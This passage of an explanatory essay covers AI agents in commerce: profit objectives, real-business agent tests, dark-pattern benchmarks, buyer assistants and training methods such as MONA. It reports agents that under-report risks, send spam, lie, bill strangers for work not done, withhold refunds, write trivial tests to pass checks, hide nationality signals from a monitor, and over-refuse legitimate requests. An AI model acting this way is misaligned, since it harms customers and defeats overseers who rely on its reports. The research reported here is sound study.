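One could object that the models were only following instructions. If they were, So replies, an equally forceful safety goal should have made them more cautious, and it didn't. This reply is incomplete because models may already treat safety as part of any job, so an instruction to protect it adds nothing new, while an instruction to maximize profit does. Either way, the operator gets fewer warnings than it would have wanted, since the main profit instruction explicitly required models not to miss material risks.

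The size of the shift also varied widely between models. It exceeded 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-Mini and was about 12 points for DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model hardly changed. All eight models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026. More reasoning may reduce the shift. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned at greater length. The effect also disappeared when the danger was plain, with every model reporting an immediate fire-safety violation whatever its goal.

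The bathroom cleaner case is the closest to exploiting customers. A survey in the document suggests that a "Warning" label would put off buyers, so a company that chose the weaker label would profit from what customers don't know, as a hotel does from a hidden parking charge. The profit goal made little difference in this case, but only because most models accepted the weaker classification even without it.

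The experiment had no score and no time horizon, so it can't show how these judgments add up. An agent that runs a business for a year has to decide many times whether a run of complaints is a coincidence or a sign of a fault. If a profit goal makes it slightly more likely each time to call the complaints minor, any human supervisors who rely on its reports will underestimate the problems customers are having.

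### Tests with real money

A model running a real business can't truthfully dismiss its customers as simulated. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices, and none of the models earned any revenue.

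The invoices are a clearer case of exploitation than most refused refunds, because a false bill brings in money only from someone who pays without checking. They also show that agents can mistreat people for profit outside a simulation, even when they don't succeed.

Good conduct in a simulation doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 71% refund rate on Vending-Bench. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the same model had 24 hours to grow a small iPhone app. It lied and sent spam, and ended the day with five more users and no new revenue. Its instructions were to grow the business as much as possible, "now", so a bad reputation had almost no time to hurt its results. The two tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the change in conduct to the time horizon.

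Earlier trials in real shops had the opposite problem. When Anthropic let Claude run a shop in its offices, the model lost money through discounts and free items, and refunds tripled under an AI "CEO" meant to impose discipline. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Simulated customers may be worse than real ones at arguing, pleading and tricking an agent. But these trials also used older models, so the contrast with the refusals of 2026 may be due as much to changes in the models as to the presence of real people.

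The latest test involves the newest models. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
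| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first on profit without serving any customers. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), although Andon Labs thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. If Claude's 11 buyers were happy with what they got, Claude did the most for customers but still ranked below Astra.

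*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the rules prohibited cold outreach and required easy refunds. Those rules excluded both the spam seen in the September test and the refused refunds seen in Vending-Bench, so the results can't show whether the newest models would have avoided either by choice. The businesses also didn't run long enough for a customer to forget a renewal.

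## AI agents that buy on a person's behalf

Customers are starting to use AI agents too. An assistant that read every fee and canceled every unwanted subscription would turn a naive customer into a sophisticated one, and would change what a long-run metric rewards. In the earlier $10 subscription example, if half of users had an assistant that canceled as soon as they lost interest, dropping the reminder email would add only $50 to average lifetime revenue instead of $100, because it would affect only the half without assistants. Improving the product would still add $50, because everyone would keep it longer. If more than half of users had such an assistant, improving the product would bring in more money than dropping the reminder.

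This calculation assumes that the assistant makes no mistakes and that the operator changes nothing else in response. If either assumption fails, exploitation may shift to people who have no assistant, or it may rely on the assistant's errors.

### How well agents resist dark patterns

Many agents shop by operating a web browser, so they meet the same dark patterns as people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrickyArena, a test site that imitates a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that can be switched on and off. The researchers ran six agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern, three times each. The pattern worked 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12% for the least susceptible agent to 72% for the most.

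The agent that fell for the pattern in 12% of runs avoided it mostly in runs where it failed its task. It avoided the pattern and finished the task in only 22% of runs, and avoided the pattern but failed the task in another 66%. Recordings of such failures mostly show agents getting stuck, or giving up before the pattern could affect them. Warnings helped only partly. In a small trial, agents that were told how to avoid a particular pattern still fell for it 43% of the time.

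*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, 100 of them on saved copies of real websites. Dark patterns worked on agents in 55% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% to 33% for people. More capable models often did worse. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 39% for the smallest to 74% for the largest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 38% to 71% as the researchers let the model reason for longer. In one case, the model dismissed a pop-up as marketing when it had little room to reason, but took the same pop-up as a hint that the product was good when it had more. As in TrickyArena, part of the increase with size may simply reflect failed attempts by the smallest model, which neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern about half the time.

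Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, found no clear gap between agents and people in how well they avoided dark patterns. They added dark patterns to 55 live consumer websites, and 25 of the 29 human participants thought the patterns belonged to the sites. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the five agents each avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so agents might compare more favorably with the average customer.

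| Dark pattern in SusBench | Avoided by people | Avoided by agents (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information, such as an extra fee | 18% | 8% to 15% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13% to 37% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34% to 52% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60% | 45% to 84% |
| Wording that shames people for refusing | 85% | 83% to 97% |

Agents coped well with patterns that apply open pressure. They did worst with preselected options and hidden fees, missing the extra fee about nine times in ten. These two patterns are also the most useful to an operator that profits from inattention, so an agent with this weakness is still a naive customer.

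All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to how agents in late 2026 would perform. The *DECEPTICON* results are still a reason to test newer models rather than assume that greater ability has solved the problem.

### Who pays when some customers have assistants

If the assistants work, they could save money for the people who have them and raise prices for everyone else. In the hotel example, guests who remained naive likewise paid more as others learned to avoid the parking charge.

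Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, looked for this effect in a simulated car-rental market. Language models played 200 customers, their assistants and six rental companies. A car rented for about $70 a day but cost the company $80, and the companies made up the difference with two charges. One was a refueling charge of up to $15, which customers could avoid only by stopping at a pump themselves. The other was a preselected add-on of up to $12, which an assistant could cancel online. After a period without assistants, half of the customers got one. Huang and Xiao then ran copies of each market from the same starting point, varying whether there were assistants and whether companies could change their terms.

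Simple arithmetic predicts that people without assistants will end up paying more. If half of customers stop paying a charge that earns the companies $10 per customer, the daily rate has to rise by $5 for everyone. A more detailed forecast, which used fixed rules in place of language models, predicted that people without assistants would pay an extra $3.60 a day.

In the 30 simulated markets, customers whose assistants could cancel for them saved $13.70 a day while the companies' terms stayed fixed. Once the companies adapted, the saving shrank to $8.70. About $5 of that came from lower bills. The rest came from getting a car at all, because customers without assistants sometimes never finished booking and had to take taxis.

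The companies raised the daily rate by $4.40, but people without assistants paid only 38 cents more a day in total, with a margin of error of 94 cents, because the companies had also cut other charges for everyone. The estimated effect was an extra cost of $1.71 in the first ten markets and a saving of 28 cents in the next twenty.

How much people without assistants pay seems to depend on the companies selling to them. The forecast's rule-based companies relied heavily on charges, and people without assistants lost $3.60 a day. When Huang and Xiao used a different family of models for every role, the companies collected little in charges to begin with, and people without assistants saved $4.70 a day. The companies behaved similarly when only their model was replaced, so the difference in how they set charges came from the companies and not from the customers.

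Sellers can also stop an assistant from acting. In the simulation, customers without an assistant canceled the add-on in time in 36% of rentals. The rate rose to 93% when an assistant advised them and 97% when it was allowed to cancel for them. But when a company accepted cancellations only by phone, the rate with an assistant fell to 13%. Few simulated companies obstructed cancellation, partly because customers favored companies with a badge for plain terms. A real company judged on retention might obstruct it, since blocking assistants would bring back the revenue from people who forget to cancel.

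### Sellers that adapt to an agent's errors

Even if everyone had an assistant, sellers could profit from the assistants' mistakes. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, examines this by simulating two sellers of subscriptions whose prices combine monthly fees, usage charges, credits and setup costs. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to describe its terms. Every description is complete, but some require more arithmetic.

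The buyer is a small language model that has either a calculator or verified totals. With a calculator, the model writes a formula for the cost of each offer, and software calculates the totals and picks the better offer. With verified totals, the model receives the correct cost of each offer and chooses itself.

| Result for the buyer | Calculator | Verified totals |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best option | 84% | 69% |
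| Average gain if all seller choices are equally likely | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Average gain once sellers choose for profit | 32.9 | 53.1 |

The calculator does better on a fixed set of offers. To see what profit-seeking sellers would do, Ning computed a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which neither seller can gain by departing from its part. When there were several, Ning used the one worst for the buyer. Sellers add a markup of 4 when they face the calculator and none when they face a buyer with verified totals.

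The difference comes from where the remaining errors occur. In one case, the model with the calculator misread the contract and left out some of the charges, though the calculator's arithmetic was correct. The model put the two offers at 129 and 162 when they cost 167 and 288, so it picked an offer worth 60 to the user over one worth 121. Errors like this can let a seller keep a sale at a higher price. In one comparison, a seller that cut its markup from 4 to 0 lost more than a quarter of its profit when the buyer used the calculator, but gained about 7% when the buyer had verified totals.

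In the hotel model, naive guests subsidized sophisticated ones. Here every user has the same agent, so no other group subsidizes them and they pay for its mistakes themselves.

However, it is uncertain which of the two kinds of help is better. When Ning repeated the whole calculation on resampled sets of contracts, the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13 to +34. The totals in the study were also free and always correct, which real ones might not be. The study does establish that an agent's accuracy on a fixed set of offers isn't enough to predict how well it will protect its user after sellers adjust.

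### A platform and its sellers exploit the same bias

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) also examines the marketplace that decides which offers the agent sees first. Language models tend to favor items near the top of a list. In one earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

Affonso's simulation has one platform, six sellers of differing quality and a buying agent. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments rather than quality. It can also award badges and place decoys. Sellers decide how much to pay for a high position and how heavily to slant their product descriptions. The platform and the sellers learn separately through Q-learning and never communicate.

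The buyer's average gain (product quality minus price) falls by 27.0% when only the platform learns and rises by 9.6% when only the sellers learn. When both learn, it falls by 37.1%, more than double the 17.4% drop that adding the two effects would give.

In the second case, sellers' slanted descriptions help buyers because better sellers earn higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions. As long as the platform ranks by quality, the slant steers the agent toward better products. Once high positions are for sale, a poor seller can buy one, and its slanted description has more effect there because the agent gives high positions more weight. The worst seller's chance of making a sale rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

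Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. It is vertical because the platform and the sellers operate at different stages of the same sale, and tacit because they make no agreement. Competition authorities usually look for coordination, but here they would find only separate businesses pursuing their own profits. A fairly simple remedy may be to keep payments from deciding the ranking entirely. With the ranking rule held fixed, sellers' slanting harmed buyers only when payments alone decided the ranking, and it still helped them when payments made up two-thirds of it.

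The simulation probably makes exploitation too easy. Its buying agent is a formula with fixed biases rather than a working language model, and it always buys something. Customers can't notice a run of bad purchases and leave the platform or a seller, so the simulation omits everything the notice, trace and leave test depends on. Sellers also don't choose their prices, so competition can't return the money to buyers as it did in the hotel model.

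### From simulated markets to real ones

Some evidence that assistants help their own users comes from real purchases. Huang and Xiao cite a randomized experiment in an online marketplace where some fees appeared only late in the purchase. A tool that displayed full prices removed most of the overcharge that these late fees would have caused for its users. But an experiment on individual users can't show how sellers would respond if half of their customers had such a tool. The simulations are useful for studying that response mainly because they show which conditions matter.

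Huang and Xiao's dollar amounts are much less likely to carry over. Their simulated customers opened the rental terms on 83% of days, while only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers tracked online opened a license agreement. The simulated customers read about the charge and then failed to act, so they were more like the gym member than the hotel guest who never thinks about parking. In a version of the market where customers didn't read the terms, people without assistants paid $5.60 more a day, though that estimate is imprecise.

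Real sellers may also have more revenue at stake than the simulated ones. Charges made up about $13 of the roughly $100 a day that the simulated customers spent, while about 70% of revenue at one of the subscription services in the card-replacement study came from inertia. If people without assistants lose most where sellers depend most on such revenue, the average from the rental market could be too optimistic for subscriptions.

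### Training agents to protect their users

An agent that reads every fee can still weaken its user's position through what it tells the seller. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for headphones using short descriptions of customers' lives and needs. The descriptions gave no budget, but the researchers wrote each one to suggest a particular spending limit between $50 and $500. A second model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the intended limit and were off by $48 on average. Removing every mention of the customer's job and lifestyle from the transcript made little difference, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices also indicated how much the customer would pay.

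A seller could use such estimates to charge each customer close to their limit. A high price that the customer can see isn't exploitation in the sense used here, but it could cancel out what the agent saved on fees. Alavi and Nozari measured the estimates but didn't have sellers set prices from them.

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to withhold information the other side could use and to resist misleading claims. To teach the first skill, they have the model reply to someone such as a landlord, and a second model that hasn't seen the user's private details tries to infer them from the reply. A judge model then scores how far the reply advanced the user's task (U) and how much private information the second model recovered (L), counting sensitive details more heavily. The reward is U − 0.5L, so a model that says nothing earns no reward.

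To learn the second skill, the model reads a mix of genuine and planted evidence and then chooses between options. It gets the highest reward when it picks the option that the genuine evidence supports and cites that evidence as its reason.

| Model | Private information leaked | Correct decisions despite planted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 37% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 6% | 71% |
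| Marin-8B before training | 57% | 52% |
| Marin-8B after training | 13% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11% | 88% |

Training also made the models' replies more useful, so the models weren't protecting their users just by refusing to talk. They still resisted misleading claims less well than the two large commercial models, and even those made the wrong choice in 12% to 16% of cases. Most of the reduction in leaks remained when the trained models faced a different opponent. But neither opponent learned from experience, whereas a real seller could keep trying approaches until one worked, as the sellers in Affonso's simulation do.

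An agent can also be so guarded that it fails its own user. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a used car without revealing the owner's lowest price. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused legitimate requests. Better instructions and further training reduced leaks only by increasing ignored requests, or the reverse, and Li and Shi suspect a structural limit. Such a limit seems less likely given Huang and colleagues' results on the same test, where their method cut a small model's ignored requests from 42% to 11% and its leaks from 12% to 10%. Li works at Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells agents that negotiate bills and cancel subscriptions.

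This kind of training depends on the developer wanting the agent to be loyal to the user. It protects the user from the other party to a deal, but a platform's own assistant belongs to that other party. Amazon, for example, has a shopping assistant called Rufus, which Affonso reports 250 million customers have used. If a platform judged its assistant by long-run revenue per customer and no legal duty of loyalty applied, the assistant would have as much incentive to overlook an unwanted renewal as the seller has to leave out the reminder.

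## Objectives that remove the reward for exploitation

Engineers may know how to train a loyal assistant, but they have little reason to do it if the operator scores the assistant on revenue from its own users. Researchers have proposed several ways to change the score and have tried most of them in simulations. The calculations here for the $10 subscription are original illustrations, not results from those papers. In that example, dropping the reminder email cuts the monthly chance that an uninterested user notices the charge from 10% to 5% and adds $100 to lifetime revenue.

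### Collecting ratings after the outcome

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely tells her that one in stock has it. If the operator asks for a rating right away, she gives a high one. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person who rates a conversation as it ends has to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. *Position* adds that comparing replies within a single session favors agreement and face-saving language, even when some disagreement would help the user more.

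Liang and colleagues show the rater the consequences of a conversation before asking for a rating. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so a language model simulates them. After the user decides what to buy, the simulator determines whether the product meets her needs, and the rater then judges the conversation. The simulator may make mistakes, but as long as it isn't shown what the chatbot told the user, the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes.

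Researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants that could see product features the user couldn't. True utility was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked a required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Training on immediate ratings raised user satisfaction but lowered true utility below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised both.

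The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the item | 64% | 23% |

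An operator that collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have had no reason to replace the worse assistant. But the study would miss an assistant that talks people out of good purchases, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating.

A rater who saw the whole relationship in hindsight would prefer that the $10 subscription keep its reminder email, because users make an average of 19 unwanted payments without it and 9 with it. But a rater who saw only the first three months would find an average difference of less than ten cents.

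Another difficulty is that real users who have forgotten a subscription have no regret to report. Asking whether they still want it would remind them, much as survey questions reminded bank customers about overdrafts. Asking users for honest hindsight would therefore have some of the same effect as sending a reminder, so an operator that depends on forgetful customers has a reason not to ask.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests learning from what people later do, such as returning an item or canceling a booking, instead of from their ratings. Politeness doesn't distort what people do, since a customer who politely gives up still doesn't buy. The idea is untested, and it would miss the harm when customers forget a subscription and so never cancel it.

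### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach and keep outcomes out of the long-range feedback. They worry that a system trained on outcomes can learn a harmful strategy that spans several steps and that no human checker understands. Their method combines "myopic optimization", which means training on the reward for the current step only, with "non-myopic approval", an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. In situation s, the system chooses the action a that maximizes

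I(s, a) + A(s, a),

where I is the immediate reward and A is the approval. The system can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only one whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. It no longer has an instrumental control incentive on anything that happens after the current step. It does still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs scored well in training but badly on the researchers' own tests. With MONA, the programs scored lower in training but higher on the researchers' tests.

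In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. After MONA training, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

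A system trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward, and it will miss good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose misbehavior they think people can still detect and correct. MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step, such as flattery.

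The method also fails if approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals about nationality came back. They see this as a warning about hindsight feedback, which also rewards an action for its consequences. Hindsight may work well against a one-step lie about a television but poorly against a strategy that influences how it is evaluated.

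A realistic overseer will also be imperfect. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studfies this in a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In the original researchers' data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training. After MONA training with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps instead of roughly a million, so the agent may have been too incompetent to cheat.

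In the subscription case, leaving out a reminder brings in money immediately. When a user has lost interest, skipping one email raises the chance of her next payment from 90% to 95%, which is worth 50 cents this month, or $5 if the operator counts the payments she would go on to make. Cutting the horizon to one month therefore removes nine-tenths of the reward for skipping the email but leaves the 50 cents. The system keeps the reminder only if the overseer values sending it at more than that. An overseer who cares about subscribers might well value it that highly, but one whose job is to forecast revenue would add back the $4.50 from later payments.

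### The value of trust

A shorter horizon can also remove a good reason to treat people well. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly because clickbait erodes users' trust.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, show that telling people to stop can increase long-run engagement. In their model, visits use up a user's interest and rest restores it. Let β be how strongly recommendations draw a fully interested user back, and α the rate at which the habit of visiting fades by itself. Their equations imply that prompting breaks raises the long-run number of visits whenever β is more than twice α. If β is four times α, prompting a break at half of all visits raises the visit rate by a third. A short-sighted system would never prompt breaks, because each one reduces engagement now. But the best schedule in the model is still the one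 that produces the most visits, so it helps people who would otherwise burn out and does nothing for someone who wants to visit less.

MONA answers the objection by having the overseer account for the value of trust. For example, the surprise $5 charge on the first bill later loses about $33 of wanted revenue, so an overseer who foresaw even 16% of that loss would make the charge unprofitable. The forecast can therefore be rough when the damage to trust is much larger than the immediate gain.

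The operator gives up the chance to learn about trust from customers who actually leave. It could use those departures to update the overseer's forecasts. But if it keeps whichever overseer produced the most profit over the year, it is selecting for long-run profit again, as the company did when it trained five help assistants on single chats and kept the most profitable one.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

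A third approach keeps the long horizon and blocks particular routes to reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe some things, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Their objective removes any reward a system could gain by changing these beliefs, rather than rewarding it for giving people the right ones.

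A path-specific objective can remove an agent's reward for pushing someone out of its way. For example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. A path-specific objective calculates the reward for each action as if the person's position were what it would have been under a default action, such as not pushing. He would then still be blocking the path, so the short way earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the path would be clear under the default action too, so the agent takes the short way. The agent responds to his position but has no reason to change it.

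The researchers also tried the method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues used. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary selection, with about the same accuracy and no change in how loyalty developed. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive to change people is enough only if people are fairly safe from unintended changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans are more pessimistic about recommenders. They examined existing remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward, and concluded that these don't adequately prevent user tampering.

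In the $10 subscription, everything depends on what the designers treat as delicate:

| What the designers treat as delicate | Credit for the better product | Credit for dropping the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $100 |
| The user's interest in the service | $0 | $100 |
| The user's awareness of the charge | $50 | $0 |

Protecting interest, which is close to what the recommender experiment did, produces the worst result. The better product earns its $50 by keeping people interested, so it gets no credit, while the missing reminder doesn't affect their interest and keeps its full reward. Protecting awareness ranks the options correctly but only makes the system indifferent to the reminder. If each email costs a tenth of a cent, the system will still drop the reminder to save money, so the designers would have to add a small reward for sending it or require it.

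They would also need a model of what each user would have noticed under the default. Experiments alone generally can't reveal this when effects span more than one step, so the method relies on simulations or further assumptions.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, let a system influence people but penalize it for moving their preferences far from a baseline. They train a model on users' past choices to infer what users prefer and predict how a new recommender would change those preferences. The recommender then maximizes the sum of three scores, which rate each recommendation by the user's current preferences, her original ones, and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. If the system gets her to like something she used to dislike, recommending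 it scores well by her current preferences but poorly by her original ones.

They tested this on simulated users who were easier to predict, and so more profitable, if the recommender could shift their tastes in a certain direction. These are the results when the researchers knew exactly how the users' tastes would change:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
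|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The sum was bound to improve, since the penalized recommender was optimized for it. The 30% drop in engagement, measured by current preferences, is more informative. An operator that cares only about engagement has no reason to accept that drop.

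Estimating preferences from behavior also made a manipulative recommender look better than it was. When Carroll and colleagues had to infer how tastes change, an unpenalized recommender's estimated sum was 7.17, while its true sum was 3.36. They still ranked it correctly below the penalized version. Real users would be harder to model, and random recommendations only approximate how someone would have developed without the system.

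Like a cap on preference change, this penalty would not stop the system from dropping the reminder. The operator could instead penalize each percentage point lost from the noticing rate. Dropping the reminder lowers that rate by five points and earns $100, so a penalty just above $20 a point would stop it. But if the system also billed under a name that customers didn't recognize, and the noticing rate fell to 1%, it would earn an extra $900 and pay about $180 in penalties. A fixed penalty per point fails here because each further point lost earns more as the noticing rate falls.

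### Limits on harm

An operator can limit harm to users instead of subtracting a penalty for it from the system's reward. It might tell the system to raise revenue while keeping refunds owed, complaints and months paid for but not used below certain levels. Extra revenue can't make up for exceeding a firm limit, but the system can still let each measure rise as far as its limit allows.

Suppose the operator requires that no more than a third of paid months be unwanted, and can measure this from usage. In the original service, the share is 31%. A system that maximizes revenue would skip about 18% of the reminder emails, which raises the share to exactly a third and earns $10 more per subscriber. The limit prevents most of the harm, but the system still produces as many unwanted months as the limit allows.

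An average can hide what happens to the people who lose. Under the same limit, a company that improves its product enough can drop the reminder entirely:

| Version of the service | Share of paid months that are unwanted | Users who make more than 12 unwanted payments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 25% |
| Better product (4% lose interest each month) | 26% | 25% |
| No reminder | 49% | 51% |
| No reminder, much better product (2.5% lose interest each month) | 32% | 51% |

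The much better product passes because people enjoy it for longer before they lose interest, which lowers the share of months that are unwanted. Once they lose interest, they fare as badly as before. A limit on the share of users who make more than 12 unwanted payments would catch this.

The problem is worse when harm falls on a few people. If 98 users each gain $5 and two each lose $100, users gain $2.90 on average. Williams and colleagues found that chatbots can learn to single out such a group even when it is only 2% of users, so an operator would need a way to find the worst-off 2% and look at them separately. Some people will also have bad outcomes by chance, and a small group's average will vary widely from month to month.

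Each limit also gives the system a reason to lower the count without reducing the harm. A complaint form that is hard to find produces fewer complaints. An agent that ignores refund requests, as Claude Opus 5 often did in Vending-Bench, may record no refunds owed. A limit on unused months rewards the system for sending an email that gets people to open the app for a second. A limit on losses among the worst-off can push a company to turn away the customers most likely to be among them, which protects them from exploitation but denies them the service.

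In the *MONA* paper's loan experiment, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The penalties fell almost to zero, but nationality continued to determine the decisions. This is good evidence that a monitored number can miss the behavior it is supposed to track. It is weaker evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide that behavior, because when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still avoided them and used a code instead. Farquhar and colleagues do expect capable systems to learn evasion from such penalties, and they compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

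### Writing the principle down

Developers can also tell a model in plain language whose interests to serve, and train it to do so. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a section titled "No other objectives" commits the company to optimizing responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This addresses the metric directly, but the word "non-beneficial" leaves room for time that users are glad to have spent, and someone still has to decide which time that is.

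Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states the company's aim that Claude be "genuinely helpful" to the people it serves and to society. It also calls Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, and that success central to Anthropic's mission. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary, explains that the constitution offers guidance on how Claude should handle helpfulness toward Anthropic, operators and users. The subscription is a hard case for such guidance because when an operator asks a model to plan its customer emails, the operator gives the instructions and the subscriber who won't get a reminder isn't part of the conversation.

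Evidence that models follow these principles under commercial pressure is thin. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company has begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle. The vending simulations are discouraging for Anthropic because Claude models released after the constitution still withheld refunds. GPT-5.5 paid every refund under the same instructions.

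Under a general principle, dropping the reminder for the $10 subscription still adds $100. The principle helps only if a model recognizes the missing email as a harm and forgoes the money. If the operator uses ordinary testing software to choose its emails, there is no model to apply the principle. A specific instruction to send a reminder before every charge would be easier to follow and to check, but the system could still send the reminder with the subject line that the fewest people open.

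## Oversight, disclosure and law

An operator can keep its system's objective secret, so outsiders usually have to judge the system by what happens to the people it deals with. Much of the evidence is in the operator's own records.

### What outsiders can observe

A breakdown of fees by customer group is more informative than an average, because a few customers may pay most of the total. Even totals can be hard to get. American banks, for example, didn't have to report overdraft fees separately from other account charges until 2015 (Sarin, 2019, *Making Consumer Finance Work*). Regulators who can demand records can see much more.

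The date each customer last used a service helps separate wanted payments from unwanted ones. The two versions of the $10 subscription have identical billing data, but their last-use dates would differ, provided people stop using a service when they stop wanting it.

Refund totals can hide ignored complaints, so an investigator needs the complaints themselves, to check how many valid ones led to payment.

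Investigators can also pose as customers, which requires no access to records. Suppose a chatbot grants 70% of valid refund requests from customers who seem careful but only 40% from customers who seem confused. Testing it with about 40 simulated customers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. However, the chatbot might recognize the test and behave better, and a test lasting a few days would miss a failure to send a reminder due months later.

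In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that trade secrecy is a central obstacle to holding algorithms accountable, and recommends impact statements and whistleblower protection. Her main concern is discrimination. She quotes a lawyer in a dispute over job advertisements that Facebook showed only to men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." A subscriber who never gets a reminder is in the same position. Whistleblower protection would help less if software had found the practice by itself, because there might be no employee who knew about it.

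### Using AI agents as auditors

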